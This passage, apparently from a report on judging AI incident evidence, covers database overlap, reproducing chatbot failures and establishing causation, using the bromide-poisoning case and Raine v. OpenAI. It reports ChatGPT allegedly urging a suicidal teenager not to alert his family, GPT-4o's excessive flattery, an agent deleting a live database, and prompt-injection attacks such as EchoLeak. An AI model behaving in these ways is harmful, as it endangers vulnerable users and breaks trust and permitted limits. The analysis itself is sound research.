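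An interval of 20 to 29% therefore looks more precise than it is. Another hundred records from the same researchers would narrow it further but would add little to what is known about how often agents cause harm. Researchers who report such a figure could show how much it changes when the largest sources are left out, as this team did.

### Agreement between databases

AI incident databases often share information, so an incident's appearance in several of them may not be independent confirmation. The MIT AI Incident Tracker re-labels the AIID's incidents, so its listing of an event adds no evidence that the event occurred. The Agent Incident Registry drew partly on incident databases, and its entries for some events outside the English-speaking world relied on the AIID's summaries. If the AIID's editors misunderstood a foreign article, both databases could contain the same mistake.

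AIM and the AIID don't copy each other, but Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on many of the same sources. Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to read, according to the database's correspondence with them, although some use alerts and searches. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. A story that many large outlets carry is likely to reach both collections, often through the same articles.

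Agreement between AIM and the AIID still has some value. If an editor and a language model read the same article and describe the same event, neither is likely to have badly misread it. But their agreement doesn't protect against a mistake in the article itself.

The databases can also appear to confirm each other's trends. In Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases of chatbots and self-harm, AIM's matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the AIID's rose from 2 to 12. Many of AIM's matches were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide. After the team removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID's matches for 2025 included six individual cases, some of which may well be the same as AIM's. Both databases still show an increase, but it is based on a few cases that the same newspapers probably covered.

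An editor has to compare the sources behind the entries to find real corroboration. If the AIID's entry on a crash cites a police report and AIM's cites an interview with a passenger, the two sources together are stronger evidence than either alone. Attaching both sources to one entry would give the same benefit.

Overlap is also a poor guide to how many incidents the databases miss. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases of a disease from two incomplete lists. If each list has 100 names and 50 appear on both, then each list includes half of the other's cases, and the total is probably about 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents are likely to be in every AI database and obscure ones in none, so the calculation would probably give too low a total. For similar reasons, Kumar and colleagues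 warn that their 115 duplicates can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed or found.

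## Reproducibility of the system's behaviour

When all the reports of an incident come from one origin, reading more of them doesn't strengthen the evidence, but someone may be able to reproduce the behaviour by running the AI system again. Reproducing it means getting the system to behave as reported under stated conditions. This is easily confused with reconstructing the original event from logs and with proving that the behaviour leads to harm, which are separate kinds of evidence.

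Suppose a programming agent deletes a company's database. Engineers reproduce the behaviour if they give the same agent the same instruction on a copy of the servers and it deletes the database again. They reconstruct the event if they find the command that deleted the data among the saved commands from that day. Proving harm takes little extra work, because losing the only copy of the data is itself the harm.

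Proving harm is much harder with a chatbot. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists who describe a case of psychosis in a chatbot user, say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness made worse. Anyone can rerun a chatbot to see whether it agrees with a delusion, but that wouldn't show whether its agreement makes people ill.

Outsiders can usually check an incident only by trying to reproduce the system's behaviour afterwards. The company or the user holds any logs that still exist, and it would be unethical to give people dangerous advice to see who follows it. Reproducing the behaviour mainly supports a claim about what the system can do, whereas an incident entry claims that the system did something on a particular occasion.

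### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, and the normal upper limit is 7.3 mg. As he improved, he told the doctors that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide that he bought online.

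The evidence for the poisoning is excellent. A laboratory measured the bromide, and the man recovered over three weeks in hospital, where he was treated and away from his supply. His recovery was a dechallenge for bromide but not for ChatGPT. The only evidence that ChatGPT was involved is the man's own account, which he gave while recovering from psychosis. The doctors had no log of his conversations. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what it had told him.

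They therefore asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The test showed that this version could name bromide in reply to a simple question, so the man's story could be true without an unusual malfunction. It couldn't show whether he had received a similar answer, whether that answer came with a warning, or whether he had said that he meant to eat the substitute. According to the case report, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The doctors also tested the wrong model if he had used version 4.0.

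The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166* does not distinguish the doctors' test of ChatGPT from the man's own conversation with it. Its description says that ChatGPT "allegedly suggested bromide as a chloride substitute without safety warnings". In the case report, however, the doctors say only that the answer they received lacked a warning. They never saw the man's conversation and do not allege that it lacked one.

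The test was also much weaker than a rechallenge, in which the same patient takes the same drug again and doctors watch for the same reaction. Here, different users asked a new question, possibly of a different version of the system, and looked only at the answer. It was more like testing another bottle from the factory that made a suspect medicine. If the second bottle is contaminated, the first probably was too, but nobody can test the first bottle now.

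Journalists put their own questions to ChatGPT when the case report came out in August 2025. Anderson (2025), in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, asked the current free version how to replace chloride in his diet. ChatGPT first asked him to clarify his goal, and it listed bromide only as an option for cleaning or disinfecting. 404 Media covered the case in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, and according to Vice, ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide to 404 Media's reporters without any warning about toxicity. The two attempts show how much the answer can vary, but neither is good evidence about the conversation in the case report, which took place with an older version.

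OpenAI was the party most likely to have a record of the conversation. While reporting *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, Live Science asked OpenAI about the case. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. The reply neither confirmed nor disputed the man's account.

### Why failure to reproduce is weak evidence

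Suppose a chatbot has a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. The chance of missing it is 0.999 in one attempt and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, in 100 independent attempts. Failing to reproduce the fault in 100 attempts is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The same formula gives the number of attempts without a fault needed to conclude that the fault's rate is below a chosen limit. For 95% confidence, a fault occurring at that limit should have no more than a 5% chance of never appearing. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, this takes 2,995 attempts, or roughly 3,000. Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event never occurs in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for samples of more than 30.

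| Attempts, all without the fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Upper 95% limit on the fault's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 26% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

An editor can also use a likelihood ratio to weigh the failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour. Suppose the editor thinks a user's story has a 50% chance of being true, and that it is true only if the chatbot has the 1-in-1,000 fault. A hundred failures are 90% likely if the fault exists and certain if it doesn't, so the ratio is 0.9 and the chance that the story is true falls only to about 47.5%. After 3,000 failures, it would fall below 5%. But if the fault occurs once in a million conversations, 3,000 failures would leave the chance at 49.9%.

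Rare faults still matter because so many people use these systems. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test with hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A one-in-a-million fault would appear about 1,000 times in every billion queries. Incident databases collect failures from across this use, so they will contain faults that almost nobody can reproduce.

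Measuring such rates can take many runs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) gave a small model extra training to write a security check that doesn't leak information through its running time. Both before and after this training, 2,000 runs typically produced no failures, so the team couldn't tell from those runs whether the training had helped. Measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

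Researchers used a shortcut to estimate how often a model fails. They reversed the effect of its training and kept adjusting it in the same direction, past its original state, until failures became common. They then measured the failure rate and used it to calculate the normal model's rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires the model from both before and after the training, and its full probabilities for each next word. A developer has these, but an ordinary ChatGPT user doesn't.

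#### When the conditions have changed

All these calculations assume that the attempts resemble the original conversation. *Bellman Language Models (2026)* applies the rule of three to conversations with AI agents and warns that the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes. An outsider trying to reproduce an incident often cannot recreate the original conditions.

Wording alone can greatly change how often a system gives a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured how likely individual queries were to produce one, and found that much of the risk often came from a few queries. A tester who paraphrases a user's question may therefore be testing a query with a far lower failure rate, and repeating it thousands of times wouldn't correct this.

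The same prompt can produce different answers. Chatbots normally choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely word, so in theory its answer should never change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Someone who asked only 100 times would have had about a 45% chance of never seeing "New York City".

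The variation came from how busy the server was. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly change the result and occasionally change which word the model outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics chips also affect answers, and that in models that reason at length, a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

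Companies also change their models without changing the product's name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of an update OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, which made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A tester who tried to reproduce a complaint about flattery with the previous week's version could easily have found nothing wrong. Some changes are meant to make reproduction fail. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak weakness in its Copilot assistant after researchers reported it, so a failed attack today wouldn't cast doubt on their demonstration.

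Many chatbots follow a system prompt, standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation and may not publish. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A tester who used the same model through its programming interface, where there may be no system prompt, could have missed the behaviour.

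Memory and long conversations are the hardest conditions to recreate. Some chatbots store information about a user and use it in later sessions, and within a conversation each answer depends on what came before. If a chatbot begins to endorse a user's delusion after three weeks of daily messages, a tester who pastes the last question into a new account is testing the chatbot under very different conditions.

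Failure to reproduce a behaviour is stronger evidence against a report when these conditions matter less. If an applicant says that a screening program rejects every CV with a gap in employment, running a few dozen test CVs through the same version could refute the claim, because the rejection should happen every time. Sometimes a system's design can settle the question without any testing, as when a chatbot that is reported to have sent an email had no access to email.

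### What a useful reproduction records

Other people can judge a reproduction only if the tester records enough about it.

- *The exact version* of the model and product, because a name such as "ChatGPT" covers many systems.
- *The date*, which helps identify silent updates and changes to the system prompt.
- *The settings*, such as temperature, memory and web search, and whether the tester used the app or the programming interface.
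- *The full transcript*, including earlier messages. A leading question can produce almost any answer, and an excerpt may hide it.
- *The number of attempts and successes*, with the rule for deciding what counted as a success.

Testers often don't report the number of attempts, even though it can change what a success means. Eichenberger and colleagues don't say how many times they asked ChatGPT about chloride. If they asked once and bromide came up, the rate for that question is probably at least 5%, since a rarer answer would appear in a single attempt less than one time in 20. If they asked 50 times and got bromide once, the same reasoning shows only that the rate is probably at least 0.1%.

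People who run a model on their own computers can replay an answer exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models, in which the user sets the seed, the number that starts the random choices. The same seed and input then give the same output even above temperature zero, though the model runs about 34% slower on average. This helps only if somebody used the mode and kept the seed before the incident. Most users of commercial chatbots can't turn on such a mode or record the seed.

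The OECD's proposed form for incident reports has an optional text field for reproduction steps. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, and number 28 is "If applicable, steps to reproduce the incident". The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

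The name and version of the system are optional too, so a submitter has to choose whether the AI was a direct cause, a contributing factor or something else, but doesn't have to identify it. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, and a victim of a deepfake scam may have no idea which program made the video. But a submitter who was using a chatbot usually knows at least its name and the date. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more criteria mandatory, and these two would be sensible additions for such cases.

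### Demonstrated capability and realised harm

Reproduced behaviour and actual harm tend to appear in different incident records. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry separates demonstrated capability from realised harm and classifies its 487 records by how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
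| Safety failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

As Kumar and colleagues point out, the overall share of 38% mostly reflects the mix of these four classes and doesn't measure the risk of using an agent.

Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations can provide strong evidence of what a system can do, because researchers choose the conditions and can often repeat the test, but they seldom provide evidence of harm. Attacks and safety failures often cause real damage, but the conditions that produced it may no longer exist, making the system's behaviour hard to reproduce.

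Some surveys of harm combine real incidents with test results. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) covers adverse effects of chatbots "both in real life and during stress testing" and acknowledges that the collection is anecdotal. This is a reasonable way to list what might go wrong, but a reader would have to separate the real cases from the tests to find out how many patients had been harmed.

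A demonstration can still make a later claim more believable. If a company reported that a crafted email had made Copilot leak company files, EchoLeak would show that such an attack had once been possible. It wouldn't be a second, independent source for the claim, because the researchers behind EchoLeak knew nothing about the company's files.

The demonstrations also cover only some of the ways agents fail. Kumar and colleagues found that in all 1,054 of InjecAgent's security tests, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of these tests could reproduce an event like the Replit deletion, in which the agent reportedly destroyed a live database without any attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still have that fault.

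### Events that nobody should or can repeat

Reproducing a system's behaviour can cause harm. Kumar and colleagues list five responsible disclosures and research demonstrations that affected real people or organisations, including one in which an attacker's code ran on the computers of 16 users who had not consented. Testers can often avoid this by using a copy of the original setup. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an agent that made changes that left a user's computer unusable. An engineer could give the same agent the same task on a spare machine, although the spare would have to match the original closely enough to trigger the fault.

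Some incidents cannot be safely repeated, such as a robotaxi crashing into a cyclist or a chatbot sending messages to a suicidal teenager. Others depended on circumstances that have passed, such as the last days of an election campaign or a brief interaction between two trading programs.

Logs can provide some of the evidence that repeating an incident would. A complete log for an agent contains the user's instructions, the system prompt, any web pages or emails that the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step. An investigator can use it to see what the system did, even if the system would never do it again. Logs may also allow a safer reproduction. For example, engineers can feed a robotaxi's recorded sensor data into the same version of its software and check whether it detects the cyclist involved, without putting a car on the road.

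Logs may not show why an agent acted, because its written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. Companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. The man with bromide poisoning had been taking bromide for three months before he reached hospital, so under a 30-day limit the company would already have deleted its copy of his first conversation.

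Users can therefore help by saving the full conversation as soon as they notice a problem. OpenAI lets people who report a problem include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find its own records. A saved copy is easier to alter than the company's log, so the two together are better evidence than either alone. In the bromide case, a log would have shown what the man asked and whether the answer included a warning, but not whether he would have found sodium bromide without ChatGPT.

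## Whether the AI system caused the harm

To decide whether a system contributed to a harm, as in the bromide case, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system's involvement, and no log can record the latter.

### The but-for test and its difficult cases

AIID editors use the but-for test to decide whether an AI system is implicated in a harm. As Atherton and McGregor describe it, the editor imagines the events without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority, and asks whether that specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way. If not, the system is implicated, even if it wasn't the only cause or the main one.

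The editor has to choose the right alternative to compare with the incident. If a robotaxi fails to detect a cyclist and hits her, the editor should compare the crash with what would have happened if the robotaxi had detected her, since the complaint is about that failure. Comparing it with a world without robotaxis wouldn't show whether the failure caused the crash, because the passenger might then have taken a taxi whose driver also failed to see her.

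The test is easy to apply when it is clear what would have happened without the AI system. For example, a lawyer who cites a case that ChatGPT invented would almost certainly not have invented the same case alone. The test works poorly in three kinds of situation.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient alone. Suppose an employer runs every application through two screening programs and rejects anyone whom either program marks down. Both wrongly mark down the same applicant. Removing just one program would not have prevented her rejection, so the test counts neither as a cause, although they plainly produced it. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each program's verdict, together with the employer's rule, was enough, so each counts. An editor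 can reach the same answer more simply by asking whether she would have been rejected if neither program had been used.

A harm can have several necessary causes. A crash may require a wet road, a cyclist without lights, a robotaxi that brakes late and a remote operator who is looking elsewhere. If removing any one of them would have prevented the crash, all four pass the test. So do more remote causes, such as the company that supplied the car's tyres. The test can't rank these causes. Atherton and McGregor therefore also require that the system played an important role in the chain of events, which is a judgement about how much it contributed rather than another fact about what would have happened without it.

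A swindler who clones a voice with software might otherwise have hired an impersonator. Atherton and McGregor include malicious use even when the software worked as designed, but whether such a case passes the test depends on how the editor describes the harm. The software was obviously necessary if the harm is "this recording deceived this woman", but may not have been if it is "a swindler stole from an elderly person". The phrase "in much the same way" doesn't specify which description to use, so the editor has to choose. A more informative entry would state what the software changed, for example that one man could telephone 500 people in a day instead of ten.

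The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 belongs to this last group. Kevin Beaumont objected that the hackers used off-the-shelf techniques, which weakens any claim that a particular break-in depended on Claude. Claude may still have made a difference by letting the hackers attack more organisations with fewer people.

Paeth and colleagues warn that even if a law required companies to report incidents, it wouldn't always be possible to tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Companies don't know everything about their own systems, customers can alter them, and logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Aviation and cybersecurity investigators work under similar uncertainty, so a database should keep these incidents and record the doubt.

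### The OECD's categories

In the OECD's proposed reporting form, Perset and colleagues list six categories for how the AI system relates to the incident. They call three of them direct and three indirect.

| Category | Meaning | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output was the primary reason for the incident | A self-driving car misreads road signals and causes a collision |
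| Contributing factor | The system played a supporting or secondary role | A traffic system directs vehicles badly and adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | The system missed a problem that it was expected to handle | A fraud detector fails to flag suspicious payments |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse (indirect) | A user depended on the system too much or used it wrongly, perhaps maliciously | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggested |
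| Human error (indirect) | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks (indirect) | The system worked as intended but broke the law | A system violates users' privacy rights |

Submitters may choose as many categories as apply and add others, which is sensible because the categories describe different things. "Direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe how much the system mattered, "failure to act" describes what it did or omitted, and "human error" describes who made the mistake. The diagnostic tool in the OECD's example gave a wrong output and was trusted too much, so it could reasonably go under "direct cause" too. Legal non-compliance is hardly a causal category, since a system can break a law without the breach causing the harm.

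None of the categories shows how good the evidence is. An angry customer who ticks "direct cause" may have less evidence than an investigator who cautiously ticks "contributing factor". Optional fields on the form let submitters link the incident to the training data, the model, or the interaction of several AI systems, and explain how. These explanations would often be more useful to a grader than the category.

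### General causation, specific causation and mechanism

Courts that hear claims about drugs and chemicals ask separately whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm (general causation) and whether it caused the harm to this person (specific causation). For AI systems, the general question might be whether months of conversation with a chatbot can worsen delusions, and the specific question might be whether they worsened a particular man's delusions.

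Researchers usually compare groups to find out whether a type of AI system can cause a type of harm, and they can use Bradford Hill's considerations to judge whether a link between exposure and harm is causal. Deciding whether a system caused the harm in a particular case requires evidence about that case. Sometimes that evidence is direct enough to make a study unnecessary. For example, if a log contains an agent's command to delete a database, and the database disappears a second later, an investigator can be confident about the cause without knowing how often agents delete databases.

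The mechanism is the chain of steps by which the system's output, action or omission led to the harm. People can establish that something causes harm long before they can explain how. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could tell that the update was responsible because the behaviour came with the new version, but it was harder to work out why the update had this effect. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, OpenAI suspected that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together caused the behaviour.

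A plausible mechanism isn't enough to show that the system caused the harm either. Describing how a flattering chatbot could strengthen a delusion is just as easy when the delusion grew stronger for some other reason.

### The probability of causation

Researchers who have measured a risk in groups can sometimes estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular case. They use the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among otherwise similar unexposed people.

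Suppose 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people suffer some harm each year, and 20 in every 100,000 exposed people do. The relative risk is 2. Of the 20 exposed cases, about 10 would have happened anyway and 10 are extra, so the chance that the exposure caused any one of them is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. In general, the extra cases make up this share of all exposed cases:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

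| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |

In most civil lawsuits, a plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some American courts have therefore treated a relative risk above 2 as a threshold for proving specific causation from group studies. This threshold matches that standard only under several assumptions.

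- *The relative risk reflects causation.* If lonely people use chatbots more and are also more often depressed, a study that ignores loneliness will give too high a figure.
- *The exposure never prevents the harm.* Suppose 20 in 100,000 people would die without chatbots, and chatbots save 10 of them but cause 10 other deaths. The total is still 20, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives 0%. Yet chatbots caused half of the deaths among their users.
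- *The exposure adds cases and doesn't merely hasten them.* If it brings forward harms that would have come a few years later, a long study may count the same number in both groups. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have warned since the 1980s that the formula can greatly understate the probability of causation for this reason.
- *The person resembles the people in the study.* An average for all adults may be far from the risk for a 16-year-old with a history of suicidal thoughts.
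- *The exposure was similar.* An hour of help with homework and six months of nightly conversations about death are both "chatbot use".

The formula is therefore best treated as a starting estimate for a person when nothing else is known about them. Evidence about the case, such as a conversation log, can raise or lower the estimate a lot.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The case is a good test of causal reasoning because both sides rely on the same conversations between Raine and ChatGPT.

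#### What the family alleges

The Raines allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received information about suicide methods, including the one he used. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), they say that a trusted person might have shown concern and urged him to find professional help, but that ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place".

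According to their complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the chat logs and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In exchanges quoted in the complaint, Adam wrote about leaving a sign of his plans where his family might find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. It later offered to help with a suicide note.

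The family also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This lets a court compare what happened with a specific alternative, in which OpenAI's technology cut off the boy's conversation with the same chatbot.

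#### OpenAI's reply

In its response, filed in court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds OpenAI's point that Adam said he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and cited the limits on its liability.

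Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

#### Weighing the two accounts

The disagreement is entirely about whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Nobody disputes that he died, that he had these conversations with ChatGPT, or that the harm was as grave as it could be.

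The counts on both sides are weaker evidence than they look. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide presumably include many of the messages in which it told Adam to seek help. The count of 100 referrals leaves out what else the chatbot wrote in the same conversations. If it talked him out of letting his mother know even once, the referrals would not undo that.

The exchange about the sign is much better evidence than a count of words, because it identifies a point at which a different answer might have led to a different outcome. If the complaint quotes it fairly, Adam was considering an action that could have led someone to intervene, and ChatGPT argued against it. This doesn't prove that he would have left the sign, that his family would have seen it, or that they could have saved him.

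Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still have contributed, since a person already at risk may be the easiest to harm. His report that other people ignored him suggests other causes, but if nobody else was responding, the chatbot's responses may have mattered more. The argument about misuse concerns responsibility and doesn't establish what he would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently.

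OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public can't judge whether the family's excerpts or OpenAI's summary is more representative. Even the full transcripts would not include what Adam said to other people or thought when he closed the app.

#### The state of the case

On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among the cases. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco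 Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

The *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the Raines, reports that the court found common questions of law and fact in the suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o. Coordinating the suits can let the court examine shared evidence on how OpenAI designed and tested the model once, but it can't settle specific causation for all of them, because each person had a different history and a different conversation.

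Charbel Habib, one of the newer plaintiffs, is the father of Mathias, who died in Lebanon at 15. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib says the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had also written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The shared vocabulary is evidence that the conversations were on Mathias's mind, but he could have brought the idea to ChatGPT or picked it up there. Checking whether the words appeared first in the chat log or in his own writing would help show which.

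### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. With a world population of about 7.9 billion, that is roughly 9.2 deaths per 100,000 people. Among a billion people with the average risk, about 92,000 would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,800 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

Chatbot users aren't representative of the world's population. They include few small children, for example, and suicide rates differ widely between countries. A better estimate might be considerably higher or lower, but it would still be in the tens of thousands. A report that somebody used ChatGPT and then died by suicide is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the death.

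Evidence that the person discussed suicide with the chatbot adds only limited support to the claim that the chatbot caused the harm, because people who are thinking about suicide may well mention it to a chatbot they use every day, whether or not it makes anything worse. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a week.

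None of this rules out that chatbots contributed to some suicides. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide among a billion users by 1%, they would cause about 920 extra deaths a year. Researchers would struggle to notice the increase, because suicide rates often change by more than 1% from one year to the next for other reasons. For a user who died by suicide and about whom nothing else was known, the formula for the probability of causation would give only 1%.

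The contents of the logs can help identify such cases. For example, a chatbot might discourage the user from seeking help in half of the deaths it contributes to, but in only 1% of the others. These figures are invented, as is the 1% increase in risk.

| | Deaths in a year | With such a log |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot contributed | 920 | 460 |
| Chatbot did not contribute | 92,000 | 920 |
| Total | 92,920 | 1,380 |

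Among the 1,380 people with such a log, the chatbot contributed to 460 deaths, or one in three, and made no difference in the rest. Such a log has a likelihood ratio of 50, so it raises the chance that the chatbot contributed from 1% to 33%. Other details in the conversation could raise the chance further. For example, the user might write that he was about to call his sister and then, after the chatbot's answer, that he won't.

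An editor needs the base rate to avoid taking every striking log as proof, but relying on it alone would mean dismissing all of them. Both mistakes are easy to make with lawsuits, because families and their lawyers bring the cases with the most disturbing conversations. This selection makes such logs seem typical of chatbot behavior, but each log is still just as informative about its own case.

### What research has found about chatbots and mental health

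No study appears to have measured the relative risk of suicide among chatbot users, though one would help answer the general question. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure milder outcomes or lack a suitable comparison group.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot.

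Surveys can also leave it unclear whether AI use caused the harm. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) reports a survey of about 21,000 American adults, in which daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first. It would therefore be unjustified to treat the result as a relative risk of 1.3 and calculate a 23% probability of causation.

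Clinical records provide cases that surveys miss. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose notes described potentially harmful consequences, including stronger delusions. The number of patients harmed by chatbots could be much higher, since staff had no routine reason to ask about them, or lower, since a note that a patient's delusions grew while he used a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused this.

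There is also evidence that chatbots can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They gave about half of them a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the Therabot group. Because the chatbot was assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of causation than the link between heavy use and loneliness. But experts had trained Therabot for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, so the result may not hold for ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, US regulators had not approved any AI chatbot to treat a mental disorder.

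The trial is also relevant to whether chatbots cause harm. If some chatbots help some people, the formula's assumption that exposure never prevents harm is probably false, and the relative risk could be close to 1 even if chatbots caused many deaths and prevented many others.

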